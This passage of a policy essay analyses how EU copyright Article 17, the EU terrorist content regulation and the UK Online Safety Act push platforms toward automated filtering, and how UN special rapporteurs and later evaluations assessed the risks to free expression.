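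The ruling therefore rests largely on the safeguards. A platform need only make its best efforts to block infringing works, but the judges read the law as requiring it to actually protect lawful uploads, not just try to. They recalled an earlier ruling that a filter which might not distinguish "adequately" between lawful and unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression. They also held that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload if finding it unlawful would take the platform's own independent assessment. The complaint procedure is an additional safeguard for mistakes that still occur.

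A filter whose blocks are wrong half the time, like the one in the illustration, would probably fail this test. But the judges set no acceptable error rate, and a literal ban on blocking anything lawful would rule out every filter that makes any mistakes. *Filtering systems that are in line with ECJ rulings* (Körner, 2022), a written question from a member of the European Parliament, raised this problem with the Commission. The judges also left national laws and the measures platforms use for later cases.

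### Germany's solution

One way to reconcile the two duties is to separate doubtful matches from clear ones before blocking anything. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Meaning of “Additional” in the Poland ruling* argues that the judgment makes this advance flagging indispensable, alongside complaints after blocking.

Germany had already written a system of this kind into its law on platforms' copyright liability, in force since August 2021. The law presumes that certain uploads are lawful, and platforms must normally keep them online until a complaint is decided. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of another person's work and combine it with other material. In addition, either the user must flag the upload as covered by an exception, or the upload must use very little of the work, such as up to 15 seconds of film or sound or 160 characters of text, and earn no significant income.

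A film review with a 12-second clip would therefore normally go online even if the filter recognised the clip. A parody with a 40-second clip would exceed the limit, but its maker could flag it as parody when the platform warned of a match. A trusted rightsholder can still have an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and found the presumption wrong. These rules answer much of Kaye's objection to blocking before review, though a private company still makes the first decision. Rightsholders can fairly object that 15 seconds may be the most valuable part of a football match, and the directive contains no such limits.

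The Commission's guidance of June 2021 directs automatic blocking at "manifestly infringing" uploads, but also lets rightsholders earmark works whose unauthorised release could cause them serious harm. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a platform that disregards such an earmark is presumed under the guidance to have failed in its duty, even if the upload is not manifestly infringing. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission expected to have to review it after the Polish case.

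### Evidence on filters and context

Article 17 entitles rightsholders to information about how platforms' measures work, but it does not oblige platforms to publish how many lawful uploads they block. YouTube publishes some figures on Content ID, its system for matching uploads with rightsholders' files. In the first half of 2021, Content ID produced about 722 million claims worldwide. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of these and won about 60% of the disputes, or roughly 2.2 million, which is 0.3% of all claims.

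That is far below the 51% in the illustration, but the two figures measure different things. In most Content ID claims, the rightsholder earns advertising money from the video instead of blocking it. Many users with a good case may never dispute a claim because they don't know the law or fear a penalty, so the 0.3% is best read as a minimum. These figures also predate most experience with Article 17, and they cannot show whether the directive made wrongful blocking more common.

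Filtering technology has changed more than the law since 2018. Kaye's remark that filters could not interpret context was accurate for software that compares fingerprints. Current AI models can describe a scene in a video, transcribe the speech and explain why the clip is funny. A platform could use a cheap matching tool to find possible infringements and have an AI model examine only those. If, in the illustration, the model cleared 90% of the lawful uploads among the matches and wrongly cleared 5% of the infringing ones, 990 lawful uploads would stay blocked instead of 9,900. About a tenth of all blocks would be mistakes. Those rates are hypothetical, and a model that can explain a joke may still be unreliable at deciding whether the joke is lawful.

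Part of the difficulty is that no model can determine from a video whether its maker holds a licence. The legal categories are also unsettled. The directive made the pastiche exception mandatory in 2019, but the CJEU's Grand Chamber did not rule on its meaning until 14 April 2026, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) reports. The case arose from more than twenty years of German litigation over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk song. An Austrian case touching on the scope of Article 17 was still pending in mid-2026.

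Better software could also raise the legal standard for platforms. Under the directive's preamble, courts should consider the "evolving state of the art" when they judge best efforts. If AI made legal assessments cheap, rightsholders could argue that a diligent platform should use it on every match. The Polish ruling is an obstacle for now, because under it the law cannot require blocks that depend on a platform's independent assessment.

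The directive requires the Commission to review it, and a Commission staff paper postponed an overall assessment of Article 17 until 7 June 2026 at the earliest. The Commission opened a call for evidence on 18 May, as announced in its *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). The stated aims include finding out whether the directive improved licensing and created a fairer market, questions closer to the rightsholders' concerns than to Kaye's. The call ran until 25 June, and an external study and a survey will support the review, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission launches copyright consultation focused on AI*.

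The Commission does not seem eager to reopen Article 17. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *Copyright* that the Commission was prioritising a separate initiative on matters such as generative AI and live-event piracy.

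## The EU terrorist content regulation and the UK online harms proposals

### One hour to remove

On 12 September 2018, three months after Kaye wrote about the copyright directive, the European Commission proposed a regulation on terrorist content that explicitly called for "automated detection tools". The copyright directive had led platforms towards filters without mentioning them.

The Commission argued that online propaganda had helped inspire several recent attacks in Europe by people acting alone. Since 2015 it had worked with companies in a voluntary group, the EU Internet Forum, which had helped produce a shared database of hashes of known terrorist material. But some companies never joined, and the Commission thought the industry as a whole was moving too slowly. It also saw terrorists using smaller services, so it made no exception for small firms or volunteer-run forums, which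 would have one hour to obey a removal order, the same as Facebook.

A court or an administrative body could order a company to take down a particular item. Authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, could also send a referral, which pointed out an item and left the company to check it against its own terms of service. The company had to be able to assess referrals quickly, but it had no fixed deadline and no duty to remove anything.

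The bill also required companies to take "proactive measures" where appropriate. Authorities could impose specific measures on a company once a removal order against it had become final. The Commission said this should not normally amount to general monitoring, but because of the gravity of terrorism it allowed authorities to depart "exceptionally" from the ban on such monitoring. Companies that systematically ignored the one-hour limit risked fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

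The Council of the European Union moved quickly and agreed its negotiating position on 6 December, the day before the rapporteurs sent their letter. The rapporteurs could still hope to influence the European Parliament and the negotiations that followed.

### The letter of December 2018

Kaye wrote this letter with Joseph Cannataci, the Special Rapporteur on privacy, and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. They began with the definition of terrorist content. The Commission's text covered encouraging "support" for a terrorist group, and "glorifying" terrorist offences if this created a danger that someone would commit one. According to EDRi, the rapporteurs found the threshold for glorification too imprecise. They also objected that the definition ignored the author's intent, and feared it would apply to journalists and human rights organisations.

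They suggested new wording, based on a model definition of incitement that Martin Scheinin had drafted in 2011, when he held the counter-terrorism mandate. Scheinin himself thought this would not work. In *The EU Regulation on Terrorist Content*, Scheinin (2019) explained that such definitions are meant for criminal trials, where a judge weighs the prosecutor's evidence of what the accused intended. An official or an algorithm examining a video has no evidence beyond the video itself, so an intent test would make the law look more precise without giving anyone the means to apply it. This objection is serious, especially with an hour to act. Taken strictly, though, it would also stop authorities from removing an obvious call for an attack until someone had gathered evidence about its author.

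The one-hour limit caused the rapporteurs "exceptional concern" because a company would have no time to examine an order properly. The Commission answered that the authority would already have decided that the material was illegal, and that a court could review that decision. But this makes the quality of the authority crucial, and the rapporteurs pointed out that nothing in the bill required it to be independent. A body with no experience of protecting human rights could issue the orders.

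Referrals worried them even more. A state that orders a removal has to justify it under the ICCPR, but a state that sends a referral can say that the company made the decision. The company would then apply its terms of service. *The UN airs ‘serious concerns’ about an EU bid* (Black, 2018) quotes the rapporteurs' observation that such terms were "frequently" more restrictive than national laws and did not mention human rights. This created a possible "escape route" from human rights oversight. If the police refer a lawful post that praises a separatist movement, and the company deletes it under a rule against "extremism", the post's author has no official order to challenge. The Commission stressed that companies were free to refuse referrals, but a company might hesitate to refuse an authority that could send a binding order next.

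The rapporteurs regarded the proactive measures as general monitoring. In their view, a filter would block material before anyone saw it and without due process, and private companies would make decisions that states should have to justify. They also wrote that severe penalties "would likely result in platforms removing lawful content", which is firmer than the "could" in Kaye's letter about NetzDG.

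There was already some evidence for this concern. *TerrReg Civil Society Letter* (2019), the January appeal to members of the European Parliament from WITNESS, Amnesty International and other groups, reported that videos disappeared after Google introduced machine learning in June 2017 to find extremist content. Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, observed the loss of hundreds of thousands of videos, including victims' recordings of shelling and films of demonstrations. Such material can matter in court. In 2017, the International Criminal Court based an arrest warrant largely on videos from social media. The episode shows that automated removal can destroy this kind of material, but because Google introduced the software voluntarily, it doesn't show how much more removal a law would cause.

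### What the final regulation changed

The EU institutions adopted *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) in April 2021, and it has applied since 7 June 2022. Whatever they wrote back to the rapporteurs, the adopted law shows which objections they were prepared to meet.

| Rapporteurs' objection | Commission's proposal | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loose definition | Covers glorifying terrorist offences and encouraging support for a terrorist group | Glorification stays; encouraging support goes, but soliciting people to take part in a group's activities remains |
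| No test of intent | None for glorification | Still none, but material published for journalism, education, art, research or countering terrorism is exempt |
| One-hour limit | One hour | One hour, but a company must get information on the procedure 12 hours before its first order, except in emergencies |
| Authorities need not be independent | No such requirement | Police and administrative bodies may issue orders, but may not take instructions when they do |
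| Referrals | Rules on how companies handle them | The rules go, but authorities may still send referrals |
| Filtering as general monitoring | Automated tools, with a possible exception to the ban | No duty to use automated tools and no exception to the ban |

The biggest change concerns filtering. "Proactive measures" became "specific measures", which a company must take only after an authority has found it "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it received two final removal orders within 12 months. The company chooses the measures, such as hiring moderators or improving the button for reporting posts. If it uses software, it must provide safeguards such as human checks. But an authority can reject the measures as inadequate, so a very large service may need filters in practice, as it does under the copyright directive.

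The exemptions give journalists and researchers an argument that the 2018 bill did not clearly offer them, but they may be able to use it only after a removal. Suppose French police order a Dutch company to take down a video that a researcher uploaded as evidence of a massacre. The company has an hour to comply. It can ask for clarification if the order contains obvious errors or too little information, but not because it considers the video legitimate research. Once the researcher has received the reasons for the removal, she has 48 hours to ask the Dutch authority to check whether the order seriously breaches the regulation or her fundamental rights. The authority then has 72 hours to decide, so the video could stay offline for five days after she receives the reasons. If the French police, citing public security, forbade the company to tell her why it removed the video, she might have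 to wait up to 12 weeks to find out.

If the Dutch authority finds a serious breach, the order lapses and the company must restore the video. This check exists only for orders from another country. If the Dutch authority had issued the order itself, the researcher would have had to challenge it in court.

In October 2021 seven UN special rapporteurs, including Ní Aoláin and Irene Khan, Kaye's successor, criticised the EU's wider counter-terrorism plans. According to EDRi's *UN Special Rapporteurs challenge EU’s counter-terrorism plans* (2021), their analysis showed that even with its safeguards, the adopted regulation failed the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

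### How the regulation works in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied the regulation at the Commission's request. Its report, *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), draws on interviews with 62 people, including officials who apply the law, platform staff, academics and campaigners. The sample was not representative, and some of the most relevant companies refused to take part. Authorities had issued their first removal orders only in 2023, so experience was still limited when most interviews took place in late 2024.

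The rapporteurs' concern about "glorification" came up again. Officials told FRA that they tried to target only clearly terrorist material but found it hard to separate glorification from radical opinions that people may lawfully express. FRA advised the Commission to consider reviewing the definition. Interviewees from every group accepted that some material must be removed quickly, though some doubted that everything the law covers is equally urgent. Small companies were particularly likely to defer to the authorities. FRA suggested letting companies with well-founded doubts challenge an order before carrying it out.

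Many authorities still preferred referrals, which they found quicker and more flexible than orders. Interviewees thought that some companies might delete referred material without a meaningful check because they expected an order to follow. The rapporteurs' "escape route" therefore remains open. Authorities have to publish how many removal orders they issue but not how many referrals they send, so outsiders cannot tell how often they use this route.

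FRA also found that companies might remove too much content to avoid being labelled "exposed". Moderation increasingly depends on automated tools, and the people who check the results may lack the time or language skills to do it well. Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of having their content wrongly removed. Authorities and platforms look mainly for jihadist material, which officials regard as a key security threat, and pay less attention to right-wing terrorism.

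It is hard to tell how much of this the regulation caused. FRA reports that large platforms find the vast majority of terrorist content with their own tools and remove it under their own terms. Google was doing so before the Commission proposed the law. The regulation may have encouraged the practice, but interviews cannot measure how much it did so or how many of the deleted posts were lawful.

At the time of the study, nobody had challenged a removal order in court. The orders may have been correct, but FRA offered other possible explanations: posts about current events soon lose their relevance, authors may have to sue in a foreign country, and some may never learn why their material was removed. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of the orders' quality.

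*Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (28 July 2026), the final report of a study by the consultancy Ecorys for the Dutch research centre WODC, was more positive. It found that the Netherlands' implementing act was "largely working as intended" and that the authority had set up a working process for finding and removing terrorist content. These findings are compatible with FRA's concerns, since an authority can remove content efficiently even if the definition it applies is vague.

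The regulation required the Commission to evaluate its effects, including those on freedom of expression, by 7 June 2024. In February 2026 the Commission was still promising to finish the evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). It does not appear to have published it since.

### Britain's duty of care

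In April 2019, while the EU was negotiating its regulation on terrorist content, the UK Government published the *Online Harms White Paper*, which set out plans for a broader law. It covered terrorism and child sexual abuse but also cyberbullying and disinformation, much of which is legal. A minister told the House of Lords that the government would create "a new duty of care on companies towards their users", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 30th April 2019* (2019).

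The idea resembles health and safety law. An employer must take reasonable precautions, and an inspector can penalise a factory for missing guard rails even if nobody has fallen. Similarly, a regulator would judge a platform's systems rather than its decisions about individual posts. The government ruled out compulsory general monitoring but saw a strong case for requiring targeted monitoring for terrorism and child sexual abuse.

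Kaye does not appear to have sent Britain a formal letter about the white paper. In a talk in London in July 2019, he questioned leaving companies to decide what is legal. That October, in a report on online hate speech to the UN General Assembly (A/74/486), he argued that states should not use internet companies to limit expression that the states themselves could not lawfully limit. That principle counts strongly against a duty to suppress harmful but legal speech, although it is a general principle, not a verdict on the British plan. The report also repeated the objection to upload filters from the December 2018 letter. His criticism of Britain's Digital Economy Bill, reported in January 2017, was about age checks for pornography and came two years before the white paper.

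British campaigners made the argument about the white paper more directly. In ARTICLE 19's *Online harms duty of care would restrict free speech in the UK*, the group's acting head, Quinn McKew, said the duty of care would give companies powers of censorship and could require upload filters. The UK Government replied to such critics in February 2020 in its first response to the white paper consultation. It said the law would not force companies to remove particular pieces of legal content, but would require them to state what they allowed and enforce those rules consistently. In *UN Human Rights Council 47*, a statement addressed to Khan, the government also promised that its laws would "uphold free expression and plurality online".

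Khan was not reassured. In a March 2022 letter quoted by the Save Online Speech Coalition, she wrote that the duties on legal but harmful content used vague terms such as "material risk" and risked "undue removal of content". She also objected that companies would have to judge offences such as hate crime, where illegal speech can be hard to distinguish from offensive speech, and that including private messages could weaken encryption. The government's assurance had not addressed the risk Kaye had raised about NetzDG, that companies would misjudge legal speech.

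In November 2022 the government dropped the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, while keeping duties to protect children from some legal material. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content, and to treat material as illegal when they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is. They must also have particular regard to freedom of expression. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

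Ofcom, the regulator, sets out recommended measures in codes of practice. Companies may use other measures if they can show that these meet their duties. In December 2024, Ofcom's first codes on illegal content recommended that many services at risk of hosting child sexual abuse images use hash matching. The codes cannot recommend automated scanning of private communications. However, the act separately allows Ofcom to require approved technology against child sexual abuse material in public or private communications, and against terrorist content in public communications.

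The first codes therefore rely on automation for material where Kaye's objections to automation are weakest. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content. A British platform could then have to use hash matching to find the same videos that the EU regulation lets it look for by other means.
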